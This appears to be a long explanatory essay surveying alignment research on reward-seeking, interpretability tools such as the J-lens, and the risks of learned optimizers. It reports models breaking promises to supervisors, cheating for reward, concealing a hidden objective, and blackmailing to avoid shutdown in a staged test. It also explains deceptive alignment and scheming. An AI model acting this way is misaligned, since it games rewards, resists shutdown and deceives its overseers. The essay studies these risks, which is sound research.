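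The online post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that the more varied a model's reinforcement learning training is, the more likely the model is to become a reward-seeker, which works out what will earn a reward and does that. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen if each of 100 updates multiplies the weight of any strategy that earned a reward by 1.1. With one environment, a trick that works only there and a general strategy like reward-seeking both grow about 13,800-fold, so whichever was more common stays ahead. With ten environments, each trick works in only ten of the updates and grows 2.6-fold, while the general strategy still grows 13,800-fold. The general strategy can then overtake the tricks even if it started a thousand times rarer.

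*Physics of RL* explores the idea with a mathematical toy model. The less likely a model was to reason about reward before training, the more varied the training has to be for such reasoning to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor. A toy model can't establish the hypothesis for large language models.

### Who is the model trying to please?

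A model that does what its grader rewards and one that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. This is the same ambiguity as in the coin problem, but varying the training, as moving the coin did, won't resolve it. Every training situation has a grader, so a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in all of them.

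Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to distinguish the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. Simply telling the model in a prompt might not work. In one of their examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought that graders would reward this. So they trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users or developers preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. If f is one of the two coding styles, the measure is

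grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

The other party always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. If a model became more likely to use a style only because the documents mentioned it, there would be little gap, since both sets mention both styles.

They applied this to several stages of one training run of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had not been through safety training. The models from later stages sided with the grader more on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied by test. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little.

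The clearest figures are in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
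|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it read that the grader rewards finishing. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. The early model broke the promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent.

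Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models trained to have particular tendencies. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Højmark's team trained three more versions to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which party each version favoured.

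These checks make it likely that the method measures what it is meant to, and the o3 results are strong evidence about the models they come from. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because all the stages belong to one training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That was one person's course project, so it doesn't count heavily against the original finding, but it suggests that we can't infer that a model seeks reward just because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

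### Sixty runs from one starting point

Predictions from a training recipe usually describe what tends to happen over many runs, and a single model can differ considerably from that tendency. In an extreme case, Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a language model with 2 billion weights 60 times, each time from the same starting point and with the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The prompts were mostly questions about the model itself and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The request for the reward was worded one way in half the runs and another way in the rest.

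The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. After training, one version called itself Llama-3 and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Many claimed to have feelings or be conscious, but some of those answered yes to almost any question. One wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as a complete, well-structured draft that deserved full marks.

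Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the set-up probably exaggerates the differences between runs, since a model that sets its own rewards can reinforce whatever quirk it develops. Runs with a fixed external reward may differ much less, as they did for the addition networks, all five of which learned to rotate. Researchers can find out how much runs vary only by repeating them, which takes little compute for a small network but a great deal for a large language model.

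If 90 out of 100 agents trained on the coin game run right, another agent trained with the same recipe has about a 90 per cent chance of running right too. Once that agent is trained, moving the coin and watching a few games will show whether it does. Højmark and colleagues had no test that simple for reward-seeking in a language model, so they had to retrain copies of each model to find out which party it would side with.

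## Does access to the weights make their content readable?

Højmark and colleagues had to retrain copies of o3 even though OpenAI holds all of its weights. Having the weights is different from knowing what they encode, but people use "white box" for both. In 2023 the term caused a long argument among alignment researchers who turned out to agree on most of the facts.

### The white-box dispute

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research, Nora Belrose (2023) called neural networks white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals". Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, contrasted them with human brains, whose 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses nobody can measure in full. Parents and teachers therefore rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, which sometimes have the opposite of the intended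 effect. Developers, by contrast, can use backpropagation to improve a neural network's performance on whatever criterion they specify.

Developers can do a lot with this access without knowing what any weight encodes. They can train a model on new examples or on people's ratings of its answers. They can restore it to the same state before every experiment, so that one test doesn't affect the next, and they control everything it receives as input. Belrose also suggested that anyone who fears the original model survives underneath the fine-tuning could have the fine-tuned model generate text and train a new network on that text from scratch, though this takes a lot of computing power.

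In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote “AI is easy to control” with Belrose, replied that their point had "~nothing to do with mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks). He claimed that optimization that uses a system's internals controls the system better than optimization that doesn't, whether or not anyone understands how the system works.

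Byrnes objected to Belrose's separate claim that people can analyze and manipulate these programs however they want at "essentially no cost". He replied that a trained model is like a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Someone who walks past a bin without knowing that it holds a suitcase full of money could take the money with almost no effort, but all the value is in knowing that it is there. Belrose answered that running a gradient-based optimizer on a network costs essentially nothing, and that she thought this was sufficient for good-enough alignment. For Byrnes, that showed only that networks are easy to change. People can easily turn the knobs on a sealed box without knowing what is inside. Nobody can adjust a simple thermostat with a broken dial, but anyone can understand it after a 30-second explanation.

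In December, Byrnes (2023) argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that everyone should stop using the terms "black box" and "white box" and accept two facts. First, people can view every weight and activation of a language model and run gradient descent on it, which they can't do even with a mouse's brain. Second, if the model answers "apple" rather than "banana", it might take decades of work to explain why in a satisfying way. By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly. Belrose doubted that any complete description of a language model could be intuitive, because the model is too complex to hold in one's head. She thought people could at best interpret selected parts, as they do with a book or a poem.

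What remains in dispute is whether developers need such explanations. Belrose thinks they mostly don't, because gradient descent takes account of everything a network computes. If a model were secretly planning to kill someone, she argues, training would almost surely make such plans less likely, since they don't help it earn better ratings. A model with two weights shows how far this argument reaches:

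output = a·x + b·z

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for b is the error multiplied by z. If z is zero in every training example, the gradient is always zero and b keeps its starting value, say 5. If z should make no difference to the answer, the model can be right on every training example and still give an answer that is 5 too high the first time z is 1. Anyone with access to the weights can see that b is 5, but they need to know what z measures to recognize this as a problem.

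Belrose's argument is therefore strong for computations that make a model's outputs worse during training. It has some force for dormant computations too, because many training procedures steadily shrink all the weights and, as she and Pope point out, training can repurpose unneeded circuitry. Neither effect is guaranteed to remove b completely. To check for something like b, developers have to try the right input or read the weights.

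Soares expects that people could eventually learn to read the weights, but thinks they would learn how to make models more capable before learning how to align them.

### Dictionaries of features

A small example shows why single units are often hard to read. Suppose two units represent three features, which training has given the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three features affect the first unit, so its value alone is ambiguous. But if only one feature is usually present at a time, the activations (−1, 1.74) can be read simply as twice the second feature.

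A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions. It minimises much the same quantity as the sparse coding behind CRATE, with the network's activations as the signal. Training produces a dictionary, which usually has many more directions than there are units, and a small encoder that calculates how much of each direction is present. Someone then has to work out what each direction represents by reading the passages on which it is most active or by having a language model describe them.

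The features researchers find depend on how large a dictionary they choose. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. Researchers must therefore decide how finely to divide a model's features before they can say what share of them they have found. Greenspan and colleagues also propose adapting methods from statistical physics to guarantee a limit on how much the detail a dictionary leaves out can affect the model.

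Circuit tracing links the features. For a particular prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. If a feature's activation is 2, and each unit adds 1.5 to a later feature, its contribution is 3. Repeating this calculation gives an attribution graph, a diagram of the main paths from the prompt to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, and states that the mechanisms behind language models' abilities are mostly unknown. Each graph explains one output in one context, so researchers need more graphs or a different method to learn what the same features do elsewhere.

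### Words from the middle layers

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that gives its results directly in words. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, its state, at each position in the text, and every layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this matrix to a state from an earlier layer. It works badly if later layers would have rearranged the numbers before the matrix was applied.

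For example, suppose the final matrix uses the first of two numbers as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". If the later layers swap the two numbers, an early state of (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). The logit lens gives "cat" for the early state, but the model's final score is higher for "dog".

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for such changes by measuring them. For each layer, they calculate

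J = average of ∂(final state)/∂(state at this layer)

The average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on later positions in the text. Multiplying a state by J before applying the final matrix gives a ranked list of the words that the state, on average, makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Only about 25 of its word directions are strongly active at any moment, and the states that can be built from so few directions make up the J-space.

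They then tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. In one test, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed the word "spider" partway through the layers, and Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered 6.

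In a larger experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping in the J-space part of another item's representation put that item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped in the remainder at the same strength. A dictionary that rebuilds 93 per cent of the variance could therefore still miss the part that determines an answer.

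The lens has helped reveal something that a behavioural test missed. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it never did. The readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before Claude started writing. When researchers removed the directions for such words, Claude threatened blackmail some of the time, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the scenario was a test. To remove those directions, the researchers needed full access and had to know which ones to remove.

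The lens does not capture most of what Claude computes. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations at any layer. When the J-space's contents are suppressed, Claude still writes fluently and answers multiple-choice questions about as well as before, though its performance on multi-step reasoning falls to near zero. In another experiment, researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

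Gurnee and colleagues list further limits. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and people sometimes can't make sense of them in later layers. The basic lens can only show concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also leaves out how the concepts are related.

### Networks with fewer connections

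Another approach is to train networks to be easier to read. In an ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs, every unit depends on all 1,000. If 99 per cent of the weights are zero, each unit depends on about ten, and a person has a better chance of following what it does. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. They looked for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out one task. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

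Sparsity makes it harder for a model to reach a given level of ability, although Gao and colleagues found that this trade-off improves as models get larger. They also want to study existing dense models by linking their internal representations to those of sparse models.

A small circuit still explains only one chosen task, and its weights may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe single weights across all of a model's text in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function might return "true" after a verb of speaking.

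To test a function, they removed the weight at every position except those where the function returned "true", and then did the reverse. Suppose the model's loss is 3.000 normally and 3.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the function returns "true" lowers the loss to 3.002, the function accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 3.009, those positions account for 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so the function scores 0.8 and passes their threshold of 0.75. The function must also return "true" at no more than half of all positions, because a function that always returned "true" would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

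The pass rates fell as the tests became stricter:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the sampled non-zero weights, all from the layers that process each token separately. Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test. The last row is a reason for caution about automated descriptions, because nearly one in eight of Pythia's weights had a description that fitted the text used to write it, but almost none of these descriptions held up reliably on other text. Even a description that passes every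 test covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Since single weights in dense networks are so rarely readable, other researchers look for better pieces to divide them into. They write a matrix of weights as a sum of components, chosen so that only a few components matter for any one input. A small example is

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 1), the second component gives zero and the first gives the whole output, (4, 4). For (1, −1), the first gives zero and the second gives (2, −2). So one component responds to what the two inputs have in common and the other to how they differ, which nobody could tell from the 3 or the 1 alone. In a real network, training has to find the components. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who mention three such methods, raise the question of whether the components reflect the network's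 own computation or the objective used to find them. Working with the raw weights of a sparse network avoids this problem.

### Finding a feature and failing to find one

None of these methods gives a complete account of a language model, so it matters what people can conclude from an incomplete one. Suppose that 10 per cent of models have some hidden objective. A tool detects it in 30 per cent of the models that have it and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of those that don't. These figures are invented, but they show why the two possible results differ in weight:

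| Result | Chance that the model has the objective |
|---|---|
| Before using the tool | 10% |
| The tool finds it | 77% |
| The tool doesn't find it | 7% |

A positive result is strong evidence of presence, but a negative one hardly changes the estimate. These results depend on the tool's error rates. If the detection rate were 99 per cent, a negative result would lower the chance of presence to about 0.1 per cent. If the false alarm rate were as high as the detection rate, a positive result would not change the estimate.

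In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the J-lens showed signs of a hidden objective that the logit lens missed. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this objective. "Reward" and "bias" often appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even to an unrelated question such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model, so an auditor using only that lens would have found nothing. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

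The J-lens also misses information that a model is using. When researchers asked Claude to continue a passage that called for the past tense, it used that tense correctly, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when they asked Claude when the events took place.

Finding a feature also supports only a limited claim. One model was trained on documents about cheating, then learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in the readouts before the reinforcement learning began. They were evidence that those concepts were active, but not that the model would act on them. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens, as they did with "spider".

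A negative result is weak evidence unless people know how often the tool detects what is there, which they can measure only on models whose content they already know. Models with planted objectives are useful for this, but the key ideas of the objective in Gurnee and colleagues' test had one-word names, and those of an objective that arose by itself might not. They also warn that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it bypasses the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does. For these reasons, they consider the lens a useful addition to other auditing methods but do not call it sufficient for monitoring a model.

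## Would an AI built from hand-designed algorithms be easier to align?

Sparse autoencoders and the J-lens are tools for reading a model after training, once gradient descent has determined the form of its contents. Mayer, an independent researcher, would rather write the learning algorithms by hand, so that people can reason in advance about anything the system learns. The AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, listed his project for early 2025. Byrnes discussed the plan with Mayer and argued that it would do little for alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend).

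### Controlling a model through the code that builds it

Mayer's central algorithm would build a world model, which is knowledge that a system can use to predict events and make plans. He is working first on how such an algorithm could find structure in what it observes, such as a useful action ("grab object") or concept ("tree"). Once the system worked, he would give it one narrow task with large consequences, such as uploading a human (running a person's mind on a computer).

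Mayer thinks the world model would be too large to interpret as a whole, even if its smallest parts had labels. He hopes to control it through the code that generates it. The algorithms would stay fixed while the model changed, so anything people had proved about the algorithms would remain true. People could also impose general rules of good form, much as programmers make any program easier to follow by avoiding "goto", an instruction that jumps to another place in the code. Mayer also suggests limiting how far ahead the system searches and which concepts it can use for a given task.

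Rules about a world model's form can guarantee some of its properties before the system has learned anything. Suppose the model is a Bayesian network of true-or-false variables, and the code lets no variable depend directly on more than three others. Each variable then needs at most 2³ = 8 probabilities, so a network of a million variables needs at most 8 million. Anyone can also list the three or fewer variables that directly affect any given one.

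### Goals made of unlabelled parts

Byrnes argued to Mayer that programmers can't realistically write every fact, down to the colour of tyres, into the source code. But if a learning algorithm finds the facts instead, Byrnes said, the AI's goals will refer to numbered entities in whatever structure the algorithm builds, and people can't easily tell what those entities stand for or how the goals will apply in new situations.

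Suppose a hand-written planner for the coin game searches for ways to activate entity 8593483, which was active in training whenever the agent reached the coin. People could follow every step of the search and still not know whether the entity stood for the coin or the end of the level.

Mayer chose to have an algorithm learn the facts. He replied that any way of building an intelligent system runs into this problem, so it isn't an argument against his project. Byrnes answered that it is then an argument against building any such system until someone solves it. Both replies are reasonable. The problem gives no reason to prefer neural networks, but Mayer's design doesn't solve it.

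Mayer worried that a world model could be so accurate that it contained a working copy of a person, or of a dangerous adversary, who might try to escape. He hoped that people could constrain the algorithm so that it never built such a model. Byrnes considered this risk very low and easy to reduce further. He worried more about a system whose world model, planner and outcome scorer all work as designed, but which then carries out a plan to wipe out humanity. This could happen if the system scored something in its world model as desirable when it shouldn't have.

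### Limits on search

If a planner considers ten actions at each step, a depth limit of four steps guarantees that it examines at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 sequences of actions. Mayer argued that people who know how tree search works understand what such a limit implies much better than they understand what happens when they give a neural network less computing power.

Byrnes objected that nobody knows the depth at which dangerous plans become possible, and that a dangerous plan may be shorter than the intended one. An invented example is a planner that is trying to win a research grant:

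| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Run the experiment, analyse the results, write the application, send it | 4 |
| Invent the results, write the application, send it | 3 |

With a limit of three steps, the planner can find only the fraudulent plan, and with a limit of two it finds neither. Any limit high enough to allow the honest plan also allows the fraudulent one.

Mayer's design complicates this further because his learner is supposed to discover high-level actions for itself. If it came to treat "write and send an application" as one action, a three-step limit would allow longer plans than before, even with the code unchanged. The length of the plans the limit allowed would therefore depend on what the system had learned.

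### Advice, manipulation and missing concepts

Byrnes doubted that the format of a world model has much to do with alignment. Developers need an AI that advises people without manipulating them and finds surprising solutions without cheating on its objective. Anyone can test this, he suggested, by assuming that the world model is a Bayesian network and thinking for as long as they like about how that helps. He guessed that it would help "very little".

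Suppose a network has an arrow from an AI's statement to a customer's belief about rain, and another from that belief to buying an umbrella. The arrows are the same whether the AI gives an honest forecast or invents a storm to sell umbrellas. If people knew which variable was the customer's belief, they could check whether the statement made it more accurate. The format would help them once they had identified the variables. Wentworth says that removing the labels exposes this task.

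Mayer replied that if people know how a system stores concepts, they could write a general algorithm that finds the smallest set of concepts needed for a task and makes only those available to the system. He thought that for many tasks, the AI would then be unable to think about manipulating people, even if its world model contained knowledge about manipulation. He acknowledged that this wouldn't be perfect.

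The proposal is plausible for a task such as predicting a solar cell's efficiency from its materials, which doesn't require knowledge of people. Byrnes's example was the broader task of finding the best way to design a better solar cell. People control the money and laboratories needed for experiments, so manipulating those people would help. The smallest set of concepts for doing this task as well as possible might therefore include human psychology. Mayer's own example, uploading a human, would require detailed knowledge of brains, though perhaps not of persuasion.

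Byrnes also considered other ways to keep knowledge of people out of a model. Developers could remove people from the training data, but this creates other problems. They could look for representations of people in the finished model, but then they would have to interpret it. They could represent people in a separate, hand-written module, but the learner might also represent them elsewhere, since an algorithm that can discover cars by watching a street can discover pedestrians too.

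Some researchers would leave out the planner instead. *Research Agenda* proposes an easily interpretable world model that isn't part of an agent, from which people could extract knowledge such as how to upload a mind. Scientist AI, a related proposal by Bengio in *AI Safety Research*, would explain observations and answer questions rather than act. These designs avoid having to define a planner's goals in terms of unlabelled entities, but people would still need a way to tell whether the extracted knowledge was correct.

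### Guarantees from generating code

Byrnes compared a neural image classifier with a huge Python one. Mayer argued in reply that Python code is easier to prove things about because it is made of discrete parts, and that people could rewrite it automatically to make it easier to understand without changing what it computes. He guessed that some more interpretable classifiers, though less accurate than neural networks, needed at most hundreds of lines. Byrnes said that this was certainly too few, since people easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object. He expected the rewriting to make an "even more inscrutable" program somewhat clearer, but still inscrutable.

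Mayer's best answer is that people may not need to read the world model if they can write code that generates only world models with certain properties. Programmers already rely on guarantees like this. A compiler can reject every program that tries to add a number to a word, whatever the program is for. But Mayer said he didn't know which property would keep dangerous minds out of a world model, and that understanding intelligence wouldn't directly reveal it.

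Byrnes thought that the search for such properties would fail for general reasons. He compared Mayer to someone who doesn't understand string theory but expects that learning it would suggest a way to build a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can rule out such a machine without knowing any string theory. The comparison overstates his case, because conservation of energy is a precise law with extensive experimental support, and Byrnes has no comparable law about learned world models. But he has good reason to doubt proofs about an AI's effects on the world, because the proof system doesn't include a description of the real world. People can prove that a planner never looks more than four steps ahead, but to prove that it will never harm anyone, they would need a formal description of harm and of everything the planner might affect.

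### Would the research itself be safe?

Even if Mayer's approach helped alignment researchers, it could make a good outcome less likely. In Byrnes's extreme example, someone posts the source code of a misaligned superintelligence online. Researchers could learn a great deal from the code, but the release would also doom everyone.

He expected a successful version of Mayer's system to need far less computing power than a language model, probably by orders of magnitude. Many more people could then run it, which would make it harder to govern. The system might also learn from less data and improve faster, leaving less time in which systems are only moderately capable. He added that language models arguably have safety advantages that a new design might lack, such as their reliance on human concepts and the reasoning they write out. Mayer agreed that wide access would be dangerous, and said that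 anyone with working code should try very hard not to leak it.

Other commenters disagreed about whether alignment research could come first. Charlie Steiner worried that Mayer was advancing capabilities now and leaving alignment for later. Thane Ruthenis replied that people can't work out how to keep a system on target without a model of how it will change, and that a robust alignment scheme would probably be easy to turn into instructions for building a general AI. Mayer thought, and Ruthenis agreed, that parts of the problem could be separated, because a theoretical solution to the stop-button problem (how to build an AI that lets people switch it off) might reveal much less about building a powerful AI than a method for learning a world model of Minecraft would.

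### Did AI stop being a science?

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares shares Mayer's regret that modern AI developers don't try to understand minds. Early researchers tried to develop a theory of cognition and failed. Since then, he argues, most of the field has given up trying and now trains enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He considers interpretability research an important foundation for a future science of artificial minds, and thinks humanity is unlikely to align a smarter-than-human AI without such a science.

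But Soares doesn't recommend hurrying to build that science, because he expects it to make AI more capable before it helps with alignment. He would prefer that people stop developing more powerful AI and look for other routes to a good future, such as uploading.

One reader responded that this is like saying that aerodynamics "used to be a science until people started building planes". A longer comment on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a similar comparison to the Wright brothers, who tested gliders, found that much of the published data was wrong, collected their own, and solved steering once their gliders were good enough. Another commenter replied that AI developers can make progress with a much less detailed understanding than the Wrights needed. This reply answers part of the objection, because a field can be experimental without its engineers understanding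 what they build.

Zack M. Davis's *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* prompted a similar argument in 2026. Davis had written earlier in the series that a serious alignment agenda would rest on a deep understanding of intelligence and human values, and that its engineers would know what each part of the brain does and how to write code that does the same work. A commenter objected that people who wish the field had done "the previous AI paradigm better" haven't absorbed the lessons of deep learning.

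The commenter's main example was a robot fetching milk from a fridge. Early AI programs solved problems by applying rules to symbols, but even perfect rules are useless until something turns the robot's camera view of the hallway into the right symbols. Later, builders of expert systems copied specialists' decisions into large decision trees. People could see what such a system did in each situation, but often not why. The commenter concluded that any capable AI will contain a vast collection of particular facts and habits, and that its only clean part is the search procedure that fills this collection.

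This is a strong objection to writing out a whole mind as code. It is weaker against Mayer, who also expects a short learning algorithm to produce a huge model, and who says he is working on how a mind gets from raw observations to concepts. But it counts against any hope that the resulting model would be simple. Another commenter doubted that large systems have to be so opaque, pointing out that even Microsoft Word reuses simple components throughout, so a programmer can change one part without knowing every detail of the rest.

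### What a demonstration would need

Mayer and Byrnes mainly disagreed about whether rules about a world model's form can secure anything important for alignment, and they offered arguments but no experiments. Byrnes's forecast about computing power and Soares's forecast that understanding will improve capabilities first also rest on argument alone. The claim that programmers can't write in enough knowledge by hand has better support, since expert systems often failed in situations their builders hadn't recorded.

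Mayer has described a demonstration that non-specialists could judge, in which an algorithm that uses no neural networks or other black-box optimization learns Minecraft from scratch in a couple of days and then finds a diamond in under an hour. He said he had no such algorithm and wouldn't want to make it public if he did. Success would show that a hand-designed learner can work, but whether it is easier to align would need a separate test.

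For example, researchers could add simulated villagers who hand over a diamond if the agent lies to them. The designers would state beforehand that their restriction on concepts prevents lying, then run the agent with and without it. If the unrestricted agent lied and the restricted one dug for diamonds, the restriction would have made a difference. If neither lied, they would learn little. The designers would also need to check whether other variables carried the same information about villagers, and whether a neural network of similar skill could be restricted just as well.

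Soares sets a higher standard for a science of AI. Researchers would write small programs by hand that do things only trained systems can do so far, and would predict strange failures before seeing them. Several teams with these abilities would also have competing theories of how AI minds will work at larger scale. Even then, he warns, a theory that succeeds in the laboratory might fail the first time an AI has the power to betray people, as Newtonian mechanics fails at speeds near that of light. A proof about hand-written code could still apply to such an AI, but only to the properties it covers. For example, a proof that the planner examines no more than 11,110 sequences would still hold, but one of those sequences might be a way to betray its makers.

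## Which alignment arguments need knowledge of the content?

The proof about the depth limit on Mayer's planner holds whatever the planner has learned, but the danger it poses depends on its world model and on which outcomes it scores highly. This suggests a test for alignment arguments. If a conclusion could be true of one model and false of another with the same algorithmic form but different learned content, knowing the form isn't enough to establish it.

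People may still have good grounds for such a conclusion, because they usually know much about how the model was trained too. How much they need to know depends on whether they want to show that something could happen, that it probably will, or that it is true of the specific model they are studying.

### Could a model learn a goal of its own?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training could produce a model with a goal its makers did not choose. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good weights.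 If the trained model also carries out a search with its own objective, it is a learned optimizer.

Sometimes a model's form is enough to tell whether it is an optimizer, meaning that it runs a search. A lookup table with a separate entry for every input never searches, whatever its entries. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent, always searches because its designers built in a tree search. The form of a large ordinary network isn't enough to tell, because one set of weights might encode a search and another a collection of heuristics.

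The argument starts from the way training selects weights:

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π for a way of behaving, and E for an average over situations. O_base is the objective that programmers chose for training, and O_mesa is the one that the weights represent. Training scores only behaviour, so it affects O_mesa only indirectly. Suppose a lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, ten seconds after the press, and the reward depends on the lamp. A model that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press as often as they can. Their behaviour doesn't distinguish the two objectives, even though the delay in the data shows that the reward comes from the lamp.

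Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect searches in models that face varied tasks. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose that training can supply P bits and that there are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a search that adds x bits in every situation uses up f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

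(P − f(x))/N + x

With invented values of P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best amount of search grows with variety:

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Bits per situation with that search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

This toy model leaves out whether gradient descent could reach such a search. Gradient descent makes small improvements, and part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than none. But Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms, so it is at least possible for training to produce one. The agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin shows that training can also produce the wrong goal, though that agent may have learned a habit rather than a search. To accept that a learned optimizer with another goal could arise, people need to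 know what the architecture can represent and how training selects weights, but they don't need to inspect the model they are worried about.

Applying the most worrying part of the argument to a model does require knowing the model's content. That part concerns a model that behaves well only so that training won't change it, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent runs five times on a small grid. Its makers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. They can modify it after the first run and after the second, but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they leave it alone and it reaches B on the other three.

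The strategy makes sense only if the agent cares about later runs, knows that training selects for reaching A, and expects the threat of modification to end. An agent with the same architecture that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it. These conditions concern the agent's goals and beliefs, so nobody can check them from its equations. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it would be hard even to tell whether a given model was an optimizer, because interpretability was limited and "optimizer" had no precise general definition.

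### Is scheming likely?

It is harder to show that training will probably produce such a model. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it tries to score well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming must value gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, since scoring well now would help it get any of these later. So among the possible models that score well, more are schemers than non-schemers, and one might conclude that training will probably select a schemer.

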